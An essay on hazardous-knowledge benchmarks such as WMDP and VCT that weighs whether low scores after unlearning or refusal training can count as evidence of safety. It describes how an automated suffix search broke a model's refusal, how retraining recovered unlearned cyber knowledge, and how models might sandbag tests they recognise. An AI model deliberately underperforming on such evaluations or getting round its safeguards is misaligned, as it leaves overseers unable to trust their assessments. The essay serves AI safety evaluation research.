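# Treating high hazardous-knowledge scores as warnings but never low scores as proof of safety

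## What the scores measure and what mitigation changes

AI developers and outside evaluators routinely test new AI models on dangerous subjects: the biology of pathogens, the chemistry of toxic agents, and the techniques of computer intrusion. The resulting hazardous-knowledge score is an easily measured proxy for whether the model would help somebody carry out an attack, which is hard to measure directly. Some people who rely on these scores hold that a high score is a warning, but that a low score doesn't prove a model is safe once its developer has applied a safety measure.

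In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Yi-34B, an openly downloadable language model from 01.AI, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It answered 76.3% correctly, where blind guessing gets 25%. They then applied unlearning, a procedure that changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, and the score fell to 30.9%. The model's score on a broad exam of academic subjects fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%, so the procedure left its general performance mostly intact, though its score on ordinary virology dropped almost to chance.

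The original model's score is evidence that it held a good deal of relevant knowledge, but not that an attacker could get at it, since the model refused when the researchers asked outright for dangerous help. An automated search for odd strings of text to add to the prompt broke that refusal in under 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, the same search produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which supports the low score, although the researchers tried just one prompt in biology and one in cybersecurity. But when they unlearned a different model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cyber questions recovered. The low score is therefore fairly reassuring if the attacker can only send questions to a company's server, but it offers very little reassurance if the attacker has a copy of the model and can retrain it.

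### The two tests

The questions in that experiment come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cyber attacks; an earlier version had 4,157, more than half of them on cyber. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty universities, consultants and firms. Specialists sketched how an attack might proceed, then wrote questions an attacker would run into along the way. In cyber, they concentrated on finding vulnerabilities and writing the code that exploits them, because that stage often takes the most skill. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

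WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would help people build one. Its questions instead cover what Li and colleagues call precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To check whether these questions are a reasonable proxy, they used 122 biology questions that they had removed during writing as too sensitive to publish. Yi-34B and a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it cannot show that either set measures how much a model could help someone cause real harm.

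Multiple-choice questions may also fail to distinguish a model that understands a fact from one that has memorised it from a published paper. The authors warn that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. The questions don't test whether a model would pass the knowledge on to a user in a helpful and timely way.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety to test knowledge closer to practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which include images or grew out of niche problems the contributors had met in their own experiments. The writers tried to make the questions hard to look up, and they seem to have succeeded. Expert virologists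 with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary from the test's launch. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%.

An expert average of 22.1% is above chance here, though it would be below chance under WMDP's scoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommended format, in which each question offers four to ten statements and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so a blind guesser would score a few percent at best.

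SecureBio focused VCT on virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and deliberately excluded general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

Current models do very well on both tests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0% on WMDP's biology questions, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cyber. AI Frontiers gives the human expert baseline on WMDP as 60%. On VCT, xAI reports 67.4% for the same model. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ahead of every human expert who had taken the test. A revised VCT with 279 questions appeared in July 2026. Reflection AI compared 13 open models on its text-only part, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts.

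Ranking models by those VCT figures would be a mistake. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found that developers sometimes report the same test in different ways, and gave VCT as an example. The fifteen-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may partly reflect differences in how the test was run. To avoid this problem, SecureBio now runs every model through one standard procedure and publishes the results on a dashboard.

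### From knowledge to an attack

A good deal has to happen between a correct answer on an exam and a harmed victim. It helps to split the path into four links:

1. The model has the knowledge.
2. It turns the knowledge into advice that a particular person can use.
3. The person, with that advice, succeeds at a task such as growing a virus or breaking into a server.
4. The person completes an attack, which usually takes many such tasks, along with materials, money and a failure to get caught.

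WMDP sits on the first link. VCT sits between the first and the second, because much of useful laboratory advice is troubleshooting failed experiments. AI Frontiers calls performance on VCT "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". But a model taking the test picks from statements somebody else has written, and does not have to draw the relevant details out of a confused beginner. In its own report, Reflection AI describes VCT as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and adds that the test does not directly assess willingness to help, success in the laboratory or any improvement in a user's performance.

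A model can have hazardous knowledge and decline to share it. Most safety measures act on its willingness to share that knowledge.

The quantity that people actually care about is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task that comes from having the AI model. In symbols,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

No question-and-answer test can measure uplift, because no person is attempting anything. That takes a trial with human participants, and somebody still has to decide what help people would have without the model. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which twenty people were asked to plan, on paper only, the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The company compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can already download, because it wanted to know what Beam would add to the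 help already available. By that measure, a model with a very high hazardous-knowledge score could have zero uplift, which is one reason some people doubt that high scores are much of a warning.

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, recognized that attackers may be limited by access to reagents and equipment rather than by knowledge. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease this limit, and that some of the knowledge in question is about how to get around it, such as how to evade checks on synthetic DNA orders. This seems a good reason to test for knowledge, but it leaves open how much uplift a given score implies.

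### Mitigations, and the scores on either side of them

Mitigations are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and there are four main kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Filters are separate systems that screen what users send to the model or what it sends back, and block or divert whatever looks dangerous. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Data removal takes dangerous material out of the training data before the model learns from it. Each can lower a score in a different way, and some leave the knowledge in the model.

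A pre-mitigation score is the score before the developer applies such a measure, and a post-mitigation score is the score afterwards. For unlearning, Yi-34B's pre-mitigation score is 76.3% and its post-mitigation score is 30.9%. Grok 4.6's scores are pre-mitigation because xAI ran the biology and chemistry tests without the safeguards that customers encounter, in order to see the model's full ability. xAI measured refusals separately, and with safeguards on, the model refused 100% of xAI's own set of dangerous biology requests. The same model answered nine in ten of WMDP's biology questions correctly with safeguards off, so neither figure can replace the other.

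An examiner can grade the wrong model by accident. Anthropic states that two of its 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that, as of August 2026, Fable 5 handed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5. An examiner who put virology questions to Fable 5 through the ordinary service could therefore end up grading Opus 5.

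"Pre-mitigation" is also a matter of degree. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, but the model itself could still refuse. It refused no questions on VCT. On a related test about human pathogens of particular concern, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio reports scores that correct for refusals. Reflection AI ran the same pathogen test but counted any response that didn't match the reference answer as wrong, including refusals, so a model that could answer but refuses gets the same mark as one that can't answer. To interpret a hazardous-knowledge score, readers need to know which mitigations were on and how the evaluator marked refusals.

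### The one-sided rule

Two more terms are needed. A trigger is a result that sets off a consequence: a developer adds stronger safeguards, say, or a forecasting question resolves YES. A clearance is a result that somebody accepts as sufficient ground for treating a model as safe in the respect tested. The one-sided rule is then:

*A high hazardous-knowledge score may act as a trigger, but a low post-mitigation score may never act as clearance.*

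The word "may" in the first half is only permissive, so a high score need not trigger anything drastic. Li and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a WMDP score above some threshold could flag a model for fuller evaluation by biosecurity experts. The first half also covers high scores from any stage, so a high score after unlearning is a warning about the unlearning as well as the model. The second half only rules out calling a model safe because of a low score, and does not imply that the model is dangerous.

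People can hold the second half in a strong form or a weak one, and a good many disagreements about the rule turn on which they have in mind. The difference is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(result | dangerous) / P(result | not dangerous).

In the strong form, a low post-mitigation score is not evidence either way. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because a dangerous model with a mitigation is as likely to score low as a harmless model. An evaluator who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would still think so after seeing the low score.

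In the weak form, the low score has some weight but is never enough alone. If its likelihood ratio is one half, the same evaluator would lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 33%, which would not justify declaring the model safe. The score could, however, be combined with other evidence. For Yi-34B, that might include the failed 2,500-step attack and Li and colleagues' finding that simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could recover little of the missing knowledge. Under the strong form, the 30.9% score would add nothing, so the case for safety would rest entirely on those other results. The strong form is a much bolder claim because it requires the low score to be equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous. A single mitigation that really removed the knowledge would be enough to cast doubt on it.

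Neither form covers a low score from an unmitigated model. Here Li and colleagues lean against the rule, writing that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", while models with high scores are "not necessarily unsafe". Later in the paper, they warn that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning". The two passages are consistent if the first is about unmitigated models and the second is about models later altered to score low.

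An unmitigated model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, but it may also score low because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not put in enough effort to get its best performance. The cause can be trivial. Reflection AI's test instructions had a dollar sign in the answer template, and some models copied it into their answers. The marking software treated these clear answers as missing until the company set it to ignore the dollar sign.

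## The argument for trusting high scores and discounting low ones

The case for the one-sided rule begins with the fact that a model can get a high hazardous-knowledge score in only a few ways but a low one in many.

A high score on WMDP nearly always means that the model has hazardous knowledge in some form. The test has 3,668 questions, too many for a model to score high by luck. A model that guessed every answer at random would score between about 23.6% and 26.4% in 95% of attempts, and would almost never reach 30%. Leaked questions or memorised papers can raise a score without much understanding, but a model that has memorised a virology paper may still recite it to someone who needs it.

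A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that poor elicitation or faulty marking hid it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that a test can put a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. They hold that no test can put an upper bound on those abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance.

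Their best example is a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. A later project, Naptime, put the same model inside better supporting software, and it then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The model had not changed, so the 5% score was far below what it could already do with better software.

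That example probably exaggerates the problem for hazardous-knowledge scores. Tools help a great deal with exploiting a software flaw, which is a long practical task, but much less with answering a multiple-choice question about viruses. Two of Barnett and Thiergart's other reasons apply better to these scores. A model can get missing information from material the user puts into the conversation, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a task in testing might succeed when given a textbook chapter. And a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

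Mitigations, which developers add deliberately, can also lower scores. Refusal training can make a model withhold what it knows, and unlearning may only hide the knowledge, as it did with Mistral-7B. A low average can also conceal the answers that matter. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that a model may refuse most requests and still give usable content on the few it answers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that a post-mitigation test gives "only a lower bound" on the harm an attacker could cause, because attackers keep inventing ways around safeguards and no tester can try them all.

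### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

Before anyone tries to lower a model's hazardous-knowledge score, the score is related to the danger because both depend on what the model has learned. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores below some bar. The developer then has good reason to choose the mitigation that lowers the score most while taking the least time and doing the least harm to general ability. Some mitigations will also lower the danger. But training the model to do badly on four-option questions about viruses would meet the bar just as well as removing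 the knowledge, and would give no protection against an attacker who asks in ordinary sentences.

This can happen even when the developer is honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes four varieties, two of which matter here. In the causal variety, the people relying on a measure intervene in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A conscientious developer risks this by making a model unlearn hazardous material and then checking the result with the same sort of question. In the adversarial variety, someone with different goals breaks the link, as a developer who mainly wants to pass might do.

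WMDP is designed to be a target. Li and colleagues state that the goal is to reduce accuracy on it while maintaining performance on other tests, so that researchers can compare unlearning methods. They reason that unlearning the precursors of a dangerous technique will also remove much of the technique. They checked directly for a Goodhart effect using 122 withheld questions and found none, because accuracy fell about as far on those questions as on the public ones. This is the right kind of check, but the withheld questions were also multiple-choice, and the people doing the unlearning had no product whose release depended on the result.

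A developer has reasons to push its hazardous-knowledge score down and hardly any to push it up, so Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt low scores but mostly not high ones. Barnett and Thiergart expect the pressure to lower scores to be worst just after a test has indicated danger, when there may be strong incentives "to find quick and incomplete fixes". Under the one-sided rule, people would distrust a low score obtained after such a fix.

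### The argument in likelihood ratios

The argument so far is only that low scores deserve less trust. A simple calculation from medicine can help show how much less.

Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, use a study of 148 patients with obstructive airway disease and 144 people without it. Of those with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for forty years or more, compared with 1.4% of those without it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 20, meaning that smoking this heavily is about twenty times as common among people with the disease.

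To use the ratio, a doctor turns a probability into odds by dividing it by the probability of the opposite:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance of disease starts with odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Learning that the patient is a very heavy smoker multiplies these odds by 20 to about 2.3, which is a probability of 69%. The likelihood ratio for smoking less than that is 71.6/98.6, or 0.73, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 7.5%. This second finding changes the probability much less because most people with the disease also smoked less than the heavy group. Deeks and Altman give the convention that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a diagnosis and a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against it.

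The same calculation works for a hazardous-knowledge score. The numbers here are invented for illustration. "Dangerous" means the model would give substantial uplift to a capable attacker who gets around whatever mitigation is in place. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before any test. Before mitigation, a dangerous model has a 0.9 probability of scoring high and a harmless one 0.3, since plenty of models know some biology without being much help to an attacker. After mitigation, those probabilities drop to 0.05 and 0.02.

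It may be easiest to picture 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous and 700 are not:

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger given the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score before mitigation | 270 | 210 | 3 | 56% |
| Low score before mitigation | 30 | 490 | 0.14 | 6% |
| High score after mitigation | 15 | 14 | 2.5 | 52% |
| Low score after mitigation | 285 | 686 | 0.97 | 29% |

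The last row matters most to the argument. Nearly every dangerous model gets a low score after mitigation, and so does nearly every harmless one. A low score therefore changes the probability by less than one percentage point and is almost no evidence of safety.

The second row counts against discounting low scores in general, because they lose their value only after mitigation. Before mitigation, a low score divides the odds of danger by seven, while a high score only multiplies them by three, so the low score is the stronger evidence. A high score is excellent evidence that a model has knowledge, but many harmless models have that knowledge too, which limits what the score can show about danger. These numbers therefore fit Li and colleagues' willingness to trust low scores from unmitigated models.

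The third row shows a limit of the rule's first half. A high score after mitigation is nearly as alarming as one before it, but only 29 models in 1,000 get one. That rarity is why the large shift from a high score can balance the tiny shift from a low one. A trigger that relied on post-mitigation scores would miss 285 of the 300 dangerous models, so it wouldn't be much use unless someone also tested the model before mitigation.

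This depends mostly on the 0.05 probability that a dangerous model still scores high after mitigation. If that probability were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, a low post-mitigation score would reduce the chance of danger from 30% to 18%, which is well worth knowing. Some mitigations may leave the probability that high. Bowen and colleagues found that several leading chatbots, tested in the form the public uses, refused almost none of WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, so their refusal training did little to lower their scores. A low score from such a model would keep much of the weight it had as evidence before mitigation.

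Even with the original numbers, the low score is evidence of safety, because 0.05 and 0.02 are not equal. Those numbers therefore don't support the strong form of the rule, but the evidence is so weak that hardly anyone should change a decision because of it.

The calculation also holds the prior chance of danger at 30%. Separate evidence that a mitigation really removes the knowledge would justify a lower prior, but the low score would still add very little.

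Low results can be strong evidence of safety in some tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides when a model produces nothing harmful in response to 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful response to 1% of such prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. The clean result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. If both rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.77 and the clean result is nearly worthless. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between how often dangerous and harmless models produce the result. In the invented numbers, mitigation closes that gap.

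### Medical tests that confirm but cannot exclude

Rapid Covid tests are much better at confirming an infection than at excluding one. *Accuracy of novel antigen rapid diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, a review, found that they detected 71.2% of infections and correctly gave a negative result to 98.9% of uninfected people. If a person has a 30% chance of being infected, a positive result raises that chance to about 97%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 11%.

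Medical students learn a mnemonic for this, SPIN and SNOUT. A positive result on a specific test rules a disease in, and a negative result on a sensitive test rules it out. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing*, call this incomplete, because a doctor needs to know the chance of disease given the result. Still, the mnemonic describes the invented example quite well. The pre-mitigation test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so it is better at ruling danger out than at ruling it in. Mitigation cuts the share of dangerous models it catches to 5%, so the test can no longer rule danger out.

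A closer parallel is testing for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that can cause ulcers and cancer. Common acid-reducing drugs and antibiotics can reduce the bacteria enough for an infected patient to test negative. *Vth Brazilian Consensus Conference on Helicobacter pylori Infection* therefore recommends that patients stop the main acid-reducing drugs 14 days before the test and antibiotics four weeks before. Stopping the drugs is like testing a model with its mitigations off. An antibiotic may have cured the infection, just as a mitigation may have removed the knowledge, but a test taken too early can't distinguish a cure from temporary suppression.

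Knoop, Gaertner and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Retesting for Helicobacter pylori*, looked at 285 patients in a German hospital whose negative results were suspect because they had been taking such drugs or had recently bled, which has a similar effect. The hospital managed to retest 65 of them once the suppressing condition had ended, and 64 were negative again.

Another 47 patients had tested positive under the same conditions. If the original testing had missed half of all infections, about 47 more would have been among the 285 negatives, and retesting 65 patients should have turned up around eleven, but it turned up only one. Patients who came back may have differed from those who didn't, but it's hard to believe that the original testing missed close to half.

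The suppressing conditions do seem to have weakened the individual tests. Each patient had two tests. Among patients who tested positive under suppressing conditions, the two tests disagreed in 35 of 47 cases, compared with 6 of 45 among the other positives. Using both tests apparently caught most of the infections that a single test would have missed.

So doctors had a well-understood reason to distrust a negative result, but in this hospital the distrust was mostly misplaced. The same could be true of some post-mitigation scores, because knowing how a mitigation could produce a false low score doesn't tell anyone how often it does. The parallel is limited, since patients don't take acid-reducing drugs to pass the test, while a developer may well choose a mitigation with the score in mind. That is a reason to discount low scores more heavily than doctors discount these negatives, but only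 retesting can show how much more.

### The argument from unequal costs

People often defend the one-sided rule by saying it's better to be safe than sorry. This argument concerns what to do at a given level of risk, and should be kept separate from the argument about evidence.

Suppose that a missed danger is *L* times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that wants to keep its expected losses low should add safeguards whenever

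p > 1 / (1 + L),

where *p* is the probability of danger. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds: release the model only if the odds of danger are no higher than 1/*L*.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the invented example, the developer should then add safeguards after either high score (56% and 52%) but not after either low score. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the developer can go ahead only after a low score before mitigation (6%). If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and none of the four results is good enough to go ahead. The developer should then add safeguards without waiting for the test, because its starting estimate of 30% is already far over the threshold.

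Missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason to set triggers early. A high score can therefore justify action even if it doesn't prove uplift and danger remains unlikely. How low the threshold can be depends on the response it triggers. It can be very low for a fuller evaluation, since a false alarm would do little harm, but holding back a useful model for months requires stronger evidence.

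But the stakes don't affect how much evidence a low score provides. With a threshold of 1%, a low score with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 would still clear the model, because it would cut the chance of danger from 30% to 0.4%. The post-mitigation score in the example doesn't clear the model because its ratio is 0.97, and it would be just as uninformative if the stakes were trivial. Someone who rejects low scores only because the stakes are high is asking for stronger evidence, and should be willing to say what would be strong enough.

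Barnett and Thiergart also support early triggers, but for a different reason. They recommend "conservative red lines", test results at which a developer commits to halt development until it can make a more principled case for safety. They would set these lines low because a model may be able to do much more in the world than it showed in the test. This argument is about the limits of the evidence, so it would hold even if false alarms were as bad as missed dangers.

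Anthropic has acted on something like the one-sided rule without stating it. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, without needing proof of danger, because after improved test results it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk, which fits an argument based on the consequences of error.

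The words "no longer" imply that Anthropic thought it could rule out such uplift for earlier models, presumably in part because they scored lower on the tests. That doesn't conflict with the rule against treating low scores as proof of safety if those scores came from models without their safeguards. Anthropic did remove the safeguards for its trials of attack planning, to see the most the model could do.

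### How far its defenders take the argument

Barnett and Thiergart's main claim, that tests cannot establish upper bounds, sounds like the strong form of the rule. But they write that a failure to find a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the model lacks it, which is closer to the weak form. They also make an exception for misuse by people, the risk that hazardous-knowledge tests address. An attacker can use only the abilities they can draw out of the model, so if evaluators are better at this than any attacker and still find no dangerous abilities, the result is evidence against that risk.

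Evaluators can gain that advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task. They lose it if attackers get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because attackers can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could meet the condition in principle but that the evaluations of 2024 did not come close. This exception gives little reason to trust a low post-mitigation score, since evaluators who leave the mitigation on have given up one of their main advantages.

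*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. The words "not yet" leave room for better tests, while *Limitations*, a chapter section in an online AI safety textbook, calls the difference between proving that a capability is present and proving that it is absent a "fundamental asymmetry". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether biological and chemical evaluations overestimate or underestimate risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several.

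*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) tried to weigh negative results formally in a real case, Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers judged that the tests of situational awareness gave "moderate confirmation" to the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours those tests measured. That is meaningful support, though it concerns a different danger from hazardous knowledge. The two reviewers who did the weighing found it a valuable discipline but got no directly useful output from it, and the review's main text gives no numerical estimates. This is a reason not to take the 29% in the invented example too seriously.

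Bowen and colleagues answer Barnett and Thiergart by accepting that test results are lower bounds and asking for generous safety margins above them. They also think low results can count in combination, so a model that shows no dangerous capabilities before mitigation and consistently refuses dangerous requests afterwards is probably safe to release, even for anyone to download.

Bowen and colleagues' own worked example shows how easy it is to forget that a score is a lower bound. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions of the commercial models, so they used the public versions' scores on WMDP's chemistry questions as a stand-in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. Using 60% as an illustrative limit, they call these results acceptable and suggest that both models "may be safe even as open-weight models". They stress that these are not definitive safety assessments.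 But they had described the scores as lower bounds on what the unmitigated models could do, and a lower bound of 55% doesn't show that the true figure is under 60%.

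## The argument that low scores must count too

One purely logical objection to the one-sided rule is that if a high score on a test would make an evaluator more worried about a model, a low score must make them less worried. Otherwise, running the test could only increase their worry, and an evaluator who knows that in advance should already be more worried.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, presents this as a consequence of probability theory, also called the law of total expectation. In symbols,

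P(danger) = P(high) × P(danger | high) + P(low) × P(danger | low).

The right-hand side averages the evaluator's two possible later beliefs, weighting each by its probability. This average must equal the present belief, so if one later belief is higher than the present one, the other must be lower.

The invented example of 1,000 models obeys this law. Before the post-mitigation test, the chance of danger is 30%. There is a 2.9% chance that the model scores high, which raises the figure to 51.7%, and a 97.1% chance that it scores low, which lowers it to 29.35%:

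0.029 × 51.7% + 0.971 × 29.35% = 30%.

The rise is about 33 times as large as the fall, and the fall is about 33 times as likely.

The strong form of the rule, on which a low post-mitigation score is no evidence at all, contradicts the rule's first half, which treats a high score from any stage as a possible warning. A low score could be no evidence only if dangerous and harmless models were equally likely to score low. They would then be equally likely to score high, so a high post-mitigation score would be no evidence either.

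A defender of the strong form could narrow it by taking warnings only from pre-mitigation scores. That would be consistent, because the law connects the possible results of a single test, and the tests before and after mitigation are separate. If a filter blocked every biology question for every model, neither a high nor a low score on the later test would be informative. But it's hard to believe every mitigation does this, since some leave traces of the model's knowledge.

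### What the logic leaves standing

In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a sign that some were secretly planning it. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, answers that a secret group might well delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no such group. An evaluator makes the same mistake by taking a high score as a sign of danger and a low score as a sign of well-hidden danger.

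Still, somebody can reasonably end up more worried on hearing that a model scored low after unlearning, because they also learn that the developer thought unlearning was necessary. Suppose that developers in the invented example mitigate only models that scored high beforehand. Learning of the mitigation then raises the chance of danger from 30% to 56.3%, and the low score lowers it slightly, to about 55.5% (if the two scores are related only through whether the model is dangerous).

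The weak form of the rule is compatible with this argument because it allows low scores to count as evidence. *Confirmation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes incremental confirmation, in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, from absolute confirmation, which philosophers usually take to mean making the hypothesis highly probable. The law guarantees that a low score gives some incremental support to safety, but clearance requires something closer to absolute confirmation. The philosopher Pruss (2016) concedes in *Absence of evidence is evidence of absence* that the evidence from an absence may be "exceedingly weak".

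How weakly a low score supports safety depends on how reliably the danger would have shown up in testing. *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a LessWrong post, compares two cases. If a bus should come every ten minutes and none has come in half an hour, that is strong evidence that the buses aren't running. A suspect's failure to confess is only weak evidence of innocence, because guilty people often don't confess. A low score is more like the missing bus when the model was well tested with its mitigations off, and more like the missing confession when the model was tested after mitigation.

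The same law also limits how reassuring a low score can be, and this limit doesn't depend on the invented likelihoods. If an evaluator is 97.1% sure that a mitigated model will score low, then a low score cannot reduce a 30% chance of danger below 27.9%, even if every model that scored high were dangerous. In general, for a low score to reduce the chance of danger from *p* to *r*, the evaluator must have given a high score a probability of at least

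(*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

For a low score to reduce the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to 5%, the evaluator must have thought beforehand that there was at least about a 26% chance of a high score. So anyone who wants to use a low post-mitigation score to clear a model should be able to say that, before the test, they thought the model had a real chance of failing it. A developer who has already adjusted the mitigation until the score came down usually can't say that.

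### Whether unlearning lowers the danger along with the score

Logically, a low score should make an evaluator less concerned that a model is dangerous, but how much less depends on what mitigations do to models. The best case for a large reduction comes from Li and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer then processes. The published version of the procedure, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), interferes with these numbers. It chooses one layer, picks a random direction and keeps that direction fixed. It then trains the model on two kinds of text, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

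total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss is the average squared distance, on hazardous text, between the model's activations and a large multiple of the random direction. Reducing it fills the chosen layer with large, meaningless numbers when dangerous subjects come up, which later layers process poorly. The retain loss is the average squared distance, on ordinary text from Wikipedia, between the model's activations and those of the original model. Reducing it preserves the model's behavior on other subjects, and α sets the weight of this loss.

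The procedure did not train on WMDP's questions. For biology, the hazardous text was a collection of scientific papers, including those from which the authors had written questions. The scores therefore didn't fall because anyone had drilled the model in wrong answers. Li and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers, where guessing gets 25%:

| Model | Biology, before → after | Cyber, before → after | General academic exam, before → after |
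|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

(The figures of 76.3% and 30.9% given earlier for Yi-34B come from the first version of the test and the procedure.)

Two comparisons suggest that these low scores reflect a targeted effect rather than general damage to the model. When the researchers applied LLMU, a rival procedure, to Zephyr-7B, its score for conversational ability fell from 7.33 to 1.00, yet it still answered 59.5% of the biology questions correctly. So a model can be badly damaged without its hazardous-knowledge score falling much. The researchers also left chemistry out of the unlearning, and in the first version of the experiment, Yi-34B's chemistry score fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%, while its biology score fell by 45 points. Apart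 from the damage to ordinary virology, the scores fell mainly where the researchers intended.

The most direct evidence that danger falls with the score comes from the 122 withheld biology questions. In the published version, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them was similar to its public score both before unlearning, when the public score was 63.7%, and after, when it was 31.2%. If RMU had only spoiled the model's answers to the public questions, the withheld score should have stayed high.

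That gives limited support for trusting the low score. With 122 questions, a score of about 31% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so it is compatible with guessing and also with a fair amount of remaining knowledge. The withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and may well draw on some of the same papers that the researchers used for unlearning. Because both sets are multiple-choice, the check also can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible.

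Li and colleagues describe their WMDP results more carefully in the paper than in the Center for AI Safety's announcement. In the announcement, they write that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". In the paper, they allow that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Simple classifiers recovered little of the missing knowledge, but they could find only what is stored in a simple way, and retraining did bring back Mistral-7B's cyber score.

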